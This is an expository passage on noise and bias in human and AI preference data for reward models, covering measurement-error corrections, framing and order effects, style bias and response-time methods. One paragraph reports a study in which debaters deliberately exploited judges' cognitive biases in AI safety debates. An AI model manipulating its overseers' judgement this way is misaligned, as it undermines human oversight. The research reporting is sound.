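Political scientists have recently had to deal with noise in conjoint experiments, which have much in common with AI preference data. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as two election candidates, whose features the researcher sets at random. The researcher then estimates how much each feature changes the share of people who choose a profile.

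Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published studies and repeated the first question a few moments later with the left and right profiles swapped. People chose the same profile 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 81% across studies. None of the 9,472 people surveyed reported noticing the repeated question. Inattention explained little of the inconsistency, since the researchers had already dropped anyone who failed an attention check. People who pass such a check can therefore still give noisy answers to other questions.

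Clayton and colleagues assume that each person prefers one profile and reports the other with probability τ. This is the agreement formula for repeated questions, with τ = 1 − p, so 75% agreement gives a τ of about 15%. Such errors pull every observed share towards one half, and the correction reverses the pull:

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

corrected effect = observed effect / (1 − 2τ)

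If a feature seems to raise the share choosing a profile by 14 percentage points and τ is 0.15, the corrected effect is 20 points. The correction always makes an effect larger, but it can reverse comparisons between groups. Suppose a feature raises the share by 12 points among beginners, who agree with themselves 68% of the time, and by 12.8 points among experts, who do so 82% of the time. Then τ is 0.2 for beginners and 0.1 for experts, so the corrected effects are 20 points for beginners and 16 for experts.

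When 73% of raters choose T, the same correction can show whether they all lean mildly towards T or are split between people who always want T and people who always want S. If they all lean equally towards T, they repeat their own choice only 61% of the time, and the corrected share who prefer T is 100%. If they are split, they repeat their own choice every time, and the corrected share stays at 73%.

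The main doubt is whether τ is the same for every pair. A random utility model implies that people make fewer errors when the options are further apart. Clayton and colleagues found almost no difference in error rates between pairs of similar profiles and pairs of very different ones in realistic surveys. Perhaps people with different political views find different pairs difficult, so the variation averages out. That averaging is less likely for AI replies, because nearly everyone would find some pairs easy. The chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves more often when they had a strong preference. A developer should therefore estimate τ separately for easy and difficult pairs. The correction also estimates only the share of people who prefer T and doesn't measure how much better T is for them.

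### Letting noise vary in a reward model

Standard reward models use one noise scale for everyone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites several attempts to relax this assumption, including methods that give each rater a separate noise scale. In these methods, rater i picks T with probability F(D/s_i), and the fit estimates D and all the s_i together. One rater's scale has to be set to 1, because only the ratios between scales are identified.

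This works if the raters share the same preferences. Suppose nine raters usually choose thorough answers and a tenth always chooses short ones. If the model allows only one D per pair and only positive noise scales, it fits the tenth rater best by making her s_i very large, which treats her choices as coin flips and removes her influence. Repeating questions would reveal the mistake, because she would give the same answer each time.

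Noise can also depend on what the rater is judging. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons from an artificial teacher and reversed 10–40% of the labels. They made some errors depend on content, such as by reversing labels more often when two movements looked alike. Then they tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong labels, which was designed for errors that are equally likely on every pair. In most settings, methods with no filter did better than RIME. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors tied to content forming a pattern, which makes them harder for a filter to identify. But when errors depended on the size of the forces in a robot's joints, a simulated walker performed better than it did with uniform errors.

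In one version, the researchers reversed every label on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. Like Wu's reversal of close pairs, this imitates a bias more than noise. More answers from a rater with such a bias would only make the model more certain of the wrong ranking.

### Averages that give confident people too little weight

Pooling raters' answers can give the wrong average even if every rater answers sensibly. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people like one option slightly more than another and 30% like it much less. If the utility differences are +1 and −4, with a noise scale of 1 for everyone, the average is −0.5, so the option is worse for the population as a whole. But people choose it 52% of the time, because however strongly the 30% dislike it, they can at most reject it every time. A Bradley-Terry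 fit therefore gives it the higher score. This is the same problem as in the example of the baker with dough on her hands, but across people instead of occasions.

Aouad and colleagues show where the error comes from in a simplified case in which utility is a weighted sum of features and the features are normally distributed. The standard fit then returns a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of her choices. That variance is 0.20 when a person picks her favourite 73% of the time and only 0.02 when she does so 98% of the time, so people whose choices are nearly certain have very little influence on the average.

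The sign estimator trains the reward model with a loss that counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the rater did, whereas the usual loss also depends on how far apart the two scores are. Minimizing the sign estimator's loss pushes the model towards the majority's choice on every pair. If people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, that choice is always the option with the higher average utility. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The choice equation also implies that lapses equally likely on every pair never change which option the majority chooses, so they leave the estimator's target ranking unchanged.

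The sign estimator would not fix the example above, however. That population is not symmetric, and 52% of its choices favour the worse option, so the estimator would favour that option too. The method also recovers only a ranking, without the size of the differences.

The scale confound is a deeper problem, because it means that choices alone can't show whether the option is better or worse on average. The option is worse if the 30% have a utility difference of −4 and a noise scale of 1, as assumed above. But they would make exactly the same choices with a difference of −1 and a noise scale of 0.25, and then the average would be +0.4 and the option would be better. Someone who chooses the same way nearly every time may have a strong preference, or may have a weak one and little noise in her choices.

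### Does down-weighting a biased answer correct it?

Horter and colleagues propose using the noise scale to deal with bias as well. They write the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter that multiplies the difference in reward, as 1/s does. A language model reads each comparison and estimates the probability that a known cognitive bias, such as anchoring on a first impression, led the rater to her choice. The higher this probability is, the lower they set the rationality parameter for that comparison.

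A test of this adjustment used questions with known answers, and artificial labels in place of real raters. When three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer, a language model trained in the standard way answered correctly about 2% of the time, down from 42% before this training. With the adjustment, it answered correctly 68% of the time. With five biased labels for every correct one, the figure with the adjustment was still 54%.

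The method can correct a bias or only weaken it, depending on which labels lose weight. Suppose four raters compare two answers, three pick the biased answer S and one picks the correct answer T, and we multiply each label's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by that label's weight.

| Weight on each choice of S | Weight on the choice of T | Fitted gap between T and S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
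| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.41 |
| 0.2 | 1 | +0.51 |

Giving all four labels less weight because the question invites bias doesn't change the estimated gap for this pair. It only reduces the pair's influence on the rest of the model. Modeling all four raters as twice as noisy as usual would increase the error. The estimated gap would be −2.20, because a three-to-one majority among noisier people implies a stronger preference.

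Horter and colleagues avoid this by basing the weight on the answer that the rater chose, so someone who resists the bias keeps her full weight. The ranking then reverses once a biased choice counts for less than a third as much as an unbiased one. But the reversal depends on information from the language model, which in effect determines which answer is right. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it did little better than chance.

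Down-weighting raters is reasonable for arithmetic or logic, where a judge can be right and a majority wrong. On matters of taste, such as tone, it might discount raters for having unusual preferences. It also cannot help when every rater shares the bias, because there are no unbiased labels to weight more heavily.

A bias enters the choice equation differently, as a term b added to D, so the developer can subtract it. If three in four raters pick S, then D + b is −1.10 in units of noise. If the developer knows that b is −2, then D is +0.90 and T is better, even though most raters chose S. The developer can find b only by changing the feature that causes the bias, keeping the two answers the same, and measuring how much the choices change.

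## Varying the framing to separate it from the preference

A developer can measure how strongly a frame influences people's answers by asking the same question in different frames and comparing the results. Order is the easiest frame to vary, because the developer only has to swap the two options on the screen.

### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means using each version of a frame equally often and randomly assigning who sees which. Suppose the rater who picks T 79% of the time when it comes first and 61% when it comes second has a lapse rate of 10%, estimated from easy pairs. Subtracting 5 points from each share and dividing by 0.9 gives 82% and 62%, which have log-odds of 1.5 and 0.5. Her preference for T raises both log-odds, while the order effect raises one and lowers the other. Half their sum is therefore D/s = 1, and half their difference is b/s = 0.5.

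The calculation works only if the developer records the order of each pair and includes it as a term in the model, instead of simply mixing the two orders. The developer also has to randomize the order, or a difference in quality could look like an order effect, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' data.

For other frames, the developer has to write an opposite version. "Which answer is better?" can alternate with "Which answer is worse?", and if the form opens with one answer already selected, it can select T for half the raters and S for the rest. Such defaults affect some people more than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had filled in, and those who liked AI less left fewer of its mistakes uncorrected. Randomising order, wording and default independently produces eight versions of the question, and every answer helps to estimate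 all three effects.

The same approach works with a tie button. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked 12 annotators to compare copies of a chatbot's reply that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They gave each possible answer a weight:

first: v₁e^δ  second: v₂  tie: ν√(v₁v₂e^δ)

The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The v's are the strengths of the two copies, and ν is larger when people declare ties more readily. The factor e^δ boosts whichever copy comes first, so δ equals b/s in the choice equation.

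### Why averaging over frames is not enough

A developer often wants to know how many people prefer T, and has one answer from each person. If 60% pick T when S comes first and 90% pick it when T comes first, the average is 75%.

If the order only pulls people towards the first answer, 60% pick T in either order, 10% pick S in either order, and 30% pick whichever comes first. The average counts half of that 30% as preferring T, but nothing in the data supports using one half. Of the 70% whom the order doesn't sway, 86% (60 out of 70) prefer T.

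Goldin and Reck point out that averaging over two wordings pulls a vote share towards one half, which could change the result of a referendum that needs a supermajority. The pull can be strong. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses choices by AI judges and reports that position decided a median of 40% of items across 27 runs. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so the averages favoured neither position but were pulled towards one half.

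### Estimating the preferences of people whom the frame does not sway

Goldin and Reck turn this reasoning into a general method with four assumptions. The frame must not change which option a person prefers. Which frame people see must be unrelated to how they would choose, as when frames are assigned at random. Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames must prefer that option. The frame must push everyone it sways in the same direction, a condition they call frame monotonicity.

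Let Y(1) be the share who choose an option in the frame that favours it, and Y(0) the share who choose it in the other frame. Then

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

The numerator is the share of people who chose the option even though the frame worked against it. The term 1 − Y(1) is the share who rejected it even though the frame favoured it. Under the assumptions, only consistent choosers go against a frame, so the sum of these two shares is the proportion of consistent choosers in the population.

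In Goldin and Reck's example, an internet company asks permission to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it, and when they have to opt out, 65% allow it and 35% refuse. The 40% and the 35% choose against the default, so 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75, or 53%, of those prefer to allow it. The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so the share of all customers who prefer to allow it could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 25% do, to 65%, if all of them do.

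| Share choosing the option in each frame | Average | Consistent choosers | Consistent choosers who prefer it | Everyone who prefers it | Everyone, without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 65% | 52.5% | 75% | 53% | 40–65% | 5–100% |
| 60% and 90% | 75% | 70% | 86% | 60–90% | 50–100% |

The average is nearly right for the consistent choosers in the first row only because they happen to be split almost evenly.

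Since each person answers once, the method suits an assistant that questions its users in conversation. For each user, the assistant could choose at random between a wording that favours the full explanation and one that favours the quick fix. It would learn what share of its consistent users want short answers. If a user asks for the quick fix after hearing the wording that favours the full explanation, her answer is also better evidence of her own preference than the same answer to the other wording, because she chose against the frame.

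When the frame is the order of the answers, monotonicity is the assumption most likely to fail, because some raters may favour the answer they read first and others the one they read last. Those who favour the last answer go against the frame in both orders, so the formula counts them as consistent choosers, with half preferring each answer. This pulls the estimate towards one half, so without monotonicity the 86% in the table is a minimum.

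The damage can be worse for the whole population. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 always choose T, 5 always choose S, 40 choose whichever comes first and 35 choose whichever comes last. T gets 60 votes when it is first and 55 when it is last. If the 75 people swayed by the order all prefer S, T wins in both orders although 80 people prefer S. A developer can look for this problem by splitting raters into groups and checking whether putting T first makes any group less likely to choose it. If it does, by more than chance would explain, monotonicity is false.

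### Narrowing the bounds

The bounds are wide when the frame sways many people. Goldin and Reck suggest narrowing them with a decision quality instrument, a change that makes people more or less open to the frame without changing what they prefer. For example, an experimenter could put some people under time pressure or have them remember a ten-digit number while they choose.

Suppose the internet company gives some customers a simpler choice, and the shares who allow the use of their data become 45% and 50%. Now 95% of customers are consistent, 20 points more than before. The share who are consistent and prefer to allow it has risen by only 5 points, from 40% to 45%, so just a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share their data. The bounds on the share of all customers who want to share narrow from 40–65% to 45–50%. The company learns that at most half its customers want to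 share, although a majority of the original consistent choosers did. If the change makes only a few more people consistent, the estimate for the newly consistent customers becomes very imprecise and can be badly biased, as Goldin and Reck (2018) warn in their *Online Appendix*.

A developer could give a randomly chosen half of the raters more time to read. This would fail as an instrument if the extra time changed the preference itself, as it might for the baker who wants a thorough answer only when she isn't in a hurry. Goldin and Reck suggest checking whether the extra time affects choices in a setting with no framing effect.

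Their main application is to pensions. In April 1998 a large American firm stopped asking new employees to opt in to its pension plan and began enrolling them unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% under the old rule and 85.9% under the new one. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. Among all employees, the share who preferred to enrol was between 49.1% and 85.9%. Without assuming monotonicity, it was at least 35%.

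To estimate the share of all employees who preferred to enrol, Goldin and Reck had to make an assumption about the preferences of those whom the default swayed. If these employees had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, the share was 75%. If people overrode the default only when enough was at stake for them, it was 69%. Better-paid groups were more consistent and keener to enrol, so applying the consistent employees' figure of 77.7% to everyone would probably overstate the demand for pensions.

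The firm's own contributions belonged to an employee only after two years, so employees who expected to leave sooner had less reason to enrol. In Goldin and Reck's estimates, groups whose members tended to leave before then were less likely to prefer enrolment, and the relationship was very close. This is encouraging evidence that the method recovered people's aims.

### What noise does to the comparison

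So far we have assumed that a person who sees the same frame twice gives the same answer both times. Raters often don't, and a random change of answer between two frames looks just like sensitivity to the frame. For example, a rater who picks T 70% of the time in either order has no order effect, but will still give different answers in the two orders 42% of the time.

Noise distorts Goldin and Reck's estimate even when each person answers once. Suppose 10% of people report the opposite of what they would otherwise have chosen. The shares of 60% and 90% become 58% and 82%. The formula then classifies 76% of people as consistent instead of 70%, and estimates that 76% of the consistent people prefer T instead of 86%. If the error rate is the same in both frames, the developer can undo this distortion by first correcting each share with the formula that Clayton and colleagues used for surveys,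 and then combining the shares.

The error rate should come from repeats in the same frame. Comparing repeats in the same order with repeats in reverse order also seems a natural way to detect an order effect, but it is surprisingly weak. Let p₁ be the probability that a rater picks T when it is first and p₂ the probability when it is second, and suppose her answers are independent. Two answers in opposite orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two answers in the same order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the mean of the last two from the first leaves

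extra disagreement across orders = (p₁ − p₂)²

One rater picks T 79% of the time in one order and 61% in the other. Two of her answers disagree 44% of the time if they come from different orders and 41% if they come from the same order. The order therefore shifts her choices by 18 percentage points but adds only 3 points of disagreement. With 100 answers in each order, the 18-point shift is 2.8 times its standard error. For the 3-point difference to reach the same ratio, the developer would need nearly 4,000 pairs of answers from different orders and as many from the same order.

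A developer should therefore compare how often people choose T in each order rather than how often they change their answers. Clayton and colleagues swapped the left and right profiles when they repeated a question. By the same arithmetic, if position shifted choices by 5 points, the swap would have added only a quarter of a point to the disagreement that they treated as noise.

Comparing choice rates can miss framing effects, because opposite effects on different questions cancel. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested an AI judge on pairs of statements from political science. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study, the judge favoured the statement shown second by an average of 3.6 points on the probability scale. In the second study, the average bias was only 0.3 points. When the judge saw identical requests again, it chose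 the same winner 98.6% of the time, so noise explains few of the changes. In the second study, order probably helped the statement shown first on some pairs and the one shown second on others.

With a judge this steady, counting changed answers is informative. With human raters, noise changes too many answers for the count to be useful, so the developer has to compare choice rates separately for each type of question. Ai and colleagues found that eight AI judges failed to keep their verdict after a swap in order 31% of the time on average. The researchers ran each order once, so this figure combines the effect of order with any noise in the judges' answers.

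### How much position sways people

When people compare two chatbot answers side by side, position seems to matter little on average. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, and found that the first-listed model won 49.94% of the time. They note that this fits the dataset's balanced construction, so it may be weaker evidence about readers than the number of votes suggests. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people also chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time.

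Position has a small effect when people see four answers on the screen. Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions, and their participants ranked the last one best 28.6% of the time, against 23–24% for each of the others. When GPT-4o simulated the same participants and held the conversations itself, it ranked the first position best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. A developer who estimated b from simulated raters would get both its size and its direction wrong.

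Position can matter far more when people read long arguments one after the other. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side of a debate 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If we ignore lapses and treat all the debates as alike, the choice equation gives b = 0.45 and D = 0.08 in units of noise, so speaking first counted for over five times as much as being right. Many of these debates included a deliberate attempt to exploit a cognitive bias, but the gap was even wider in the 72 judgements without one, at 75% and 32%.

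### Biases that every frame shares

Varying the order removes only the effect of order. Goldin and Reck give the example of people choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, one of which is the default. Some stick with the default, and some are too impatient by their own long-run standards. Switching the default reveals who sticks with it, but an impatient person takes the smaller sum either way, so the method counts her as preferring it. To detect the impatience, the experimenter also has to vary the delay.

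Likewise, to find out whether a rater overvalues length, the developer has to vary the length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, turn them into lists, or add jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each new version to remove the added feature, and people compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both.

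For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. People chose the flattering version about half the time, whereas AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Reward models nearly always favoured lists and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so the majority must have favoured the list on most pairs too.

Even a careful rewrite may change more than the feature it targets. In one sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day. A reader who prefers it may want that advice and not care about the length.

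Data from ordinary use are even harder to interpret, because long answers also tend to contain more headings, lists and bold text. Zilinskas and colleagues added these features to a Bradley-Terry model. When bold text was the only feature in the model, an answer with one standard deviation more of it than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. The increase fell to 19% when the model included the other formatting features, and to 11% when it also included length and language. An 11% increase in the odds would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. Length itself added 8% to the odds.

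### Is style a frame?

These estimates show how style is related to choices, but not whether a developer should subtract its effect. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted a popular ranking of chatbots for length and formatting, and remarked that an answer's presentation is part of what people prefer. Zilinskas and colleagues give two explanations that fit their data equally well. Presentation may sway users independently of content, or better models may write clearer answers and format them more. Subtracting style removes a bias in the first case and a real part of quality in the second.

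The choice matters a lot, since adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Comparing the rankings with seven tests did not settle which was better, partly because the tests measure ability rather than what readers want. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with every test than the raw ranking did, but all the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

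Some researchers avoid the question by taking human choices as the standard. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls an AI judge's preference for formatted text a bias only where people don't share it. Two people chose the formatted version in 57% of 60 verdicts, and four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. This is a sensible way to check whether an AI judge can stand in for people, but by definition it cannot detect bias in the people themselves.

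By Bernheim and Rangel's test, style is part of the answer, just as length is. Treating length as pure bias can also harm a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods of removing length that made the model worse at predicting preferences and more than doubled its failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer. The taste for length also seems to vary, so there is no one correct amount to subtract. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judgements across languages, people favoured longer responses most often in Hindi, where they judged the longer one more relevant 85.6% of the time.

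Wording can be part of the option too. Ai and colleagues showed the same advertisements with and without a "Sponsored" label. Readers preferred unlabeled advertisements late in the reply and labeled ones at the end. Averaging the two conditions would make the positions look almost equally popular, although they weren't in either condition. The label gives readers information relevant to what they want, so a developer should estimate the preference separately for each condition.

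Still, a feature can be useful to a reader and also mislead her about the rest of the answer. Bold text may help the baker find the step she needs, but it may also make a wrong cause look authoritative. The French votes show a hint of the second effect. In the model with all the features, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. Users decided for themselves whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A developer could assign the number of exchanges at random and use it as a decision quality instrument, provided that a longer conversation didn't change how useful the formatting was.

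Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed. This would show whether bold text changes choices, but not whether the change is a mistake. To test for mistakes, the developer could plant errors in half of the answers and show each answer with and without bold text. If raters catch fewer errors when the text is bold, the bold text is impairing a judgement they were trying to get right. The developer could also randomly assign each baker one version and record how many fix their dough with each. If the formatted version helps more of them, its advantage belongs in D.

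## Using response times to measure strength of preference

Once a rater picks the better answer nearly every time, her choices reveal little about how much better it is. The time she takes to choose may reveal more, and a rating platform can record it without asking her any extra questions. People generally take longer over close decisions than over easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments that found this when people judged which of two numbers was larger and when they chose between colours. People therefore tend to spend the most time on choices where it matters least to them which option they get. This makes sense if they have to work out the difference in value as they choose, rather than knowing it beforehand.

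### How evidence builds up to a choice

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes this process. As the rater compares T and S, she gathers evidence about which is better. Her running total of this evidence starts at zero and moves towards T at an average rate of D, while random fluctuations push it up and down. She picks T if the total reaches a boundary at a, and S if it reaches −a. The closer D is to zero, the longer the total takes, on average, to reach a boundary.

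Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give formulas that amount to the following:

P(choose T) = F(2aD)

mean decision time = (a/D) × [P(choose T) − P(choose S)]

When D is zero, the mean decision time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of 1/(2a). A cautious rater sets her boundaries further apart, so she takes longer and her choices are less noisy.

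In the table, a = 1 and one unit of time is ten seconds. The last column, calculated from Sawarni and colleagues' results, shows how many times more comparisons a developer would need to estimate D just as precisely from choices alone.

| D | Picks T | Mean decision time | Extra comparisons needed without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 seconds | None |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.2 seconds | 1.2 times as many |
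| 2 | 98.2% | 4.8 seconds | 7 times as many |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2.5 seconds | 186 times as many |

The pairs in the last two rows have almost the same choice rate, but the rater decides the second about twice as fast. If she judged each pair 50 times, there would be a 40% chance that she picked T all 50 times even when D is 2, so her choices might not distinguish the pairs at all. With 20 timed answers to each pair, the gap in mean times would typically be three times its standard error. Times add little for close pairs, because she takes almost as long when D is 0.5 as when it is 0.

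Response times also seem to let us separate D from the noise scale, which we can't do from choices alone. A rater with D = 0.5 and a = 1 picks T 73% of the time, and so does one with D = 1 and a = 0.5, but the first takes 9.2 seconds on average and the second 2.3. Comparing how much two people care still requires assuming that their random fluctuations are equally large, because halving a rater's preference, fluctuations and boundary together would leave both her choices and her response times unchanged.

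### Finding the better answer without assuming a noise distribution

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times can sometimes show which answer has the higher average utility without the assumption that noise is symmetric. Let p be the share of occasions on which the rater picks T. Let G_T(t) be the share of her T choices that she makes within t seconds, and G_S(t) the same for her S choices. Then T is at least as good as S for her on average if

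(1 − p) G_S(t) ≤ p G_T(t) for every t

In words, for every time limit, she picks T within the limit at least as often as she picks S. If she picks T strictly more often for some limit, T is strictly better. The theorem assumes that she answers faster when the momentary difference in utility is larger, but it doesn't assume how much faster.

The proof turns time limits into utility differences. The answers that she gives within t seconds are those for which the momentary difference is at least some size v, in either direction. The condition therefore means that, for every v, T is ahead by more than v at least as often as S is. The average difference can be written as

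D = ∫₀^∞ [P(T ahead by more than v) − P(S ahead by more than v)] dv

Since the bracket is never negative, D can't be negative either. The analyst never has to know which v corresponds to which t.

For the baker in the earlier example, T is better by 1 on 70% of occasions and S is better by 3 on the other 30%, when she has dough on her hands. If she takes ten seconds to choose when the difference is 1 and a third of that when it is 3, then within a five-second limit she picks S on 30% of occasions and never picks T. The theorem's condition therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't rank the two options, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit would wrongly put T first. The theorem can't establish that S is better either, because she picks T more often than S once the limit reaches ten seconds.

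The assumption about speed could fail here, though. Someone with dough on her hands may answer quickly because she is in a hurry, even if she only slightly prefers S. If people hurry when they slightly prefer the worse answer, applying the theorem could lead us to rank that answer first.

If noise is symmetric, or the drift-diffusion model is correct, the condition holds whenever T is better. With unlimited data, an analyst who accepts one of these models therefore loses nothing by using the theorem. The theorem is harder to use with small samples, because the condition has to hold at every time limit and a single very fast choice of S would violate it.

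### How well the method predicts new choices

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a second result, which does assume symmetric noise, to predict choices between options that a person has not yet compared. Suppose the rater has compared T and S only with a third answer, R, and usually prefers both to R. For each of T and S, the analyst finds the time by which she has picked it over R on half of all occasions. If she picks T over R 80% of the time, this is the time by which she has made 62.5% of those T choices. With symmetric noise, a shorter time indicates a larger average utility difference from R, so the answer with the shorter time has the higher average utility.

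In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report that the method had correctly predicted 80.7% of new choices between snacks. They then tested it on two existing datasets, one of 60 people and one of 30, in which each person had made the same choices between gambles many times. It predicted 76% of new choices in one dataset, where none of four standard models exceeded 60%, and 72% in the other, where none exceeded 59%.

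This is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from response times. The standard models also assumed a particular formula for the utility of money, and may have done badly because that formula was wrong. A more informative comparison would have been with a method that ranked the gambles by how often each was chosen over the reference gamble, without using times or a formula.

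The advantage also disappeared when the researchers predicted how often people would choose each gamble, which required assuming that noise has the same shape for every pair. Their method's average error was 21 percentage points in the first dataset and 26 in the second, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard model in each. A model that assumes more about the decision process can also do well. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) applied a drift-diffusion model to the snack choices. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani put its average error at 21 points, compared with 24 for their approach.

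### Response times in reward learning

Researchers have begun to use these ideas to train reward models, mostly with simulated response times. Sawarni and colleagues start from the second drift-diffusion formula. If a = 1, and y is +1 when the rater picks T and −1 when she picks S, then D is the average of y divided by the mean decision time. A developer usually has only one answer for each pair, so a model has to predict the mean time, and errors in that prediction cause errors in the estimate of D.

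Their method limits the damage with a correction. It first makes a rough estimate d₀ of the utility difference from choices, then finds the estimate d that minimises the average of

[y − d₀(t − m) − d m]²

where t is the observed time and m is the predicted mean. Suppose D is 2, so the true mean time is 4.8 seconds, but the model predicts 6. Dividing the average of y by the prediction gives 1.61. With a rough first estimate of 1.8, the corrected method gives 1.96.

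Sawarni and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on a public dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. For the images, they simulated choices and response times, using an existing scoring model as the true preference. Their method had consistently lower error than training on choices alone. But the simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the tests don't show whether real raters' response times would help. In theory, the gain ranges from almost nothing for close pairs to the very large factors in the table above.

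Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the average preference of raters who disagree. In the earlier example, 70% of people like an option by 1 and 30% dislike it by 4. The drift-diffusion model with a = 0.5 gives the same choice rates, and implies that the people who dislike the option decide in about half the time the others take. Echenique and colleagues multiply each choice by a weight that is larger for faster answers. They prove that the average of the weighted choices gives the population's average utility difference, which is −0.5 in this example, even if each anonymous person answers only once.

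The method was tested on simulated data and on real response times from 98 people choosing between money now and more money later. The goal was to estimate the average weights people put on the amount and the delay. Adding response times to choices raised the similarity between the estimated and target weights from about 0.993 to 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. This reduced the angle between them from about 6.5 to 3.6 degrees, a real but small gain, since choices alone already came close to the target. The target was an average of models fitted to each person's choices, so the test can't show whether response times corrected for differences in noise between people.

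Giving fast answers more weight also makes the method vulnerable to lapses. With a = 0.5, an answer after 0.5 seconds has a weight of 8, while one after 2.5 seconds has a weight of 0.3, so one careless click could count as much as 25 considered choices. If careless raters mostly click on the first answer, randomising the order of the answers would balance their influence on average but leave the estimate very noisy.

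*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same drift-diffusion assumption to show that response times can help a reward model adapt to new kinds of rater when choices alone are not enough.

### The test on real comparisons of text

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about how people decide. It groups comparisons whose response times should be comparable, such as those by the same rater, and ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to predict the raters' choices and to give larger score gaps to the pairs they decided faster. Only the order of the times within a group matters, so a rater who is slow on everything doesn't appear to have weak preferences.

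In tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank performed as well as a Bradley-Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. Accuracy rose least, from 76.3% to 77.7%, when the simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model. When the researchers ranked all raters' answers together without allowing for differences in speed, accuracy fell to 69.9%, lower than with the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores response times.

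Kaufmann and colleagues then used real annotation times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI answers. They grouped comparisons by annotator and by eight bands of text length, but the times gave no useful signal of preference strength. This is the most relevant test of response times for training chat assistants. However, the times also included rating the strength of the preference, judging qualities such as truthfulness and writing justifications, so a simpler task might give a better signal.

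### Reading, pauses and personal speed

Reading time would distort the estimates even in a simpler task. The table includes a clear pair with D = 2 and a close pair with D = 0.5. If the rater spends 30 seconds reading each pair and the developer counts this as decision time, the clear preference appears 2.4 times as strong as the close one, instead of four times. If the clear pair takes 60 seconds to read and the close pair takes 20, the close preference appears slightly stronger. With enough data, choice rates alone would give the correct ratio.

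Of the proposed corrections, only grouping by rater and length has been tried on text, by Kaufmann and colleagues, without success. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a delay that is the same for every answer, but reading time varies with the text and the reader. For longer AI answers, they suggest adding length to the features that determine the drift. This doesn't fit the problem well, because a change in drift makes the rater more likely to pick one of the answers, whereas having more to read delays her whichever she picks. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times to make their proofs work, and a cap would also limit the effect of a rater taking a break.

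A platform could start the clock only after the rater confirms that she has read both answers. But she may have decided while reading, and then the clock would measure only how quickly she clicks. Asking her the same question many times, as in the gambling experiments, would make reading faster but also let her remember her earlier choice. Pooling different people's choices between the same two answers avoids this, but if fast readers tend to like thorough answers, T will seem to win quickly even if nobody prefers it strongly.

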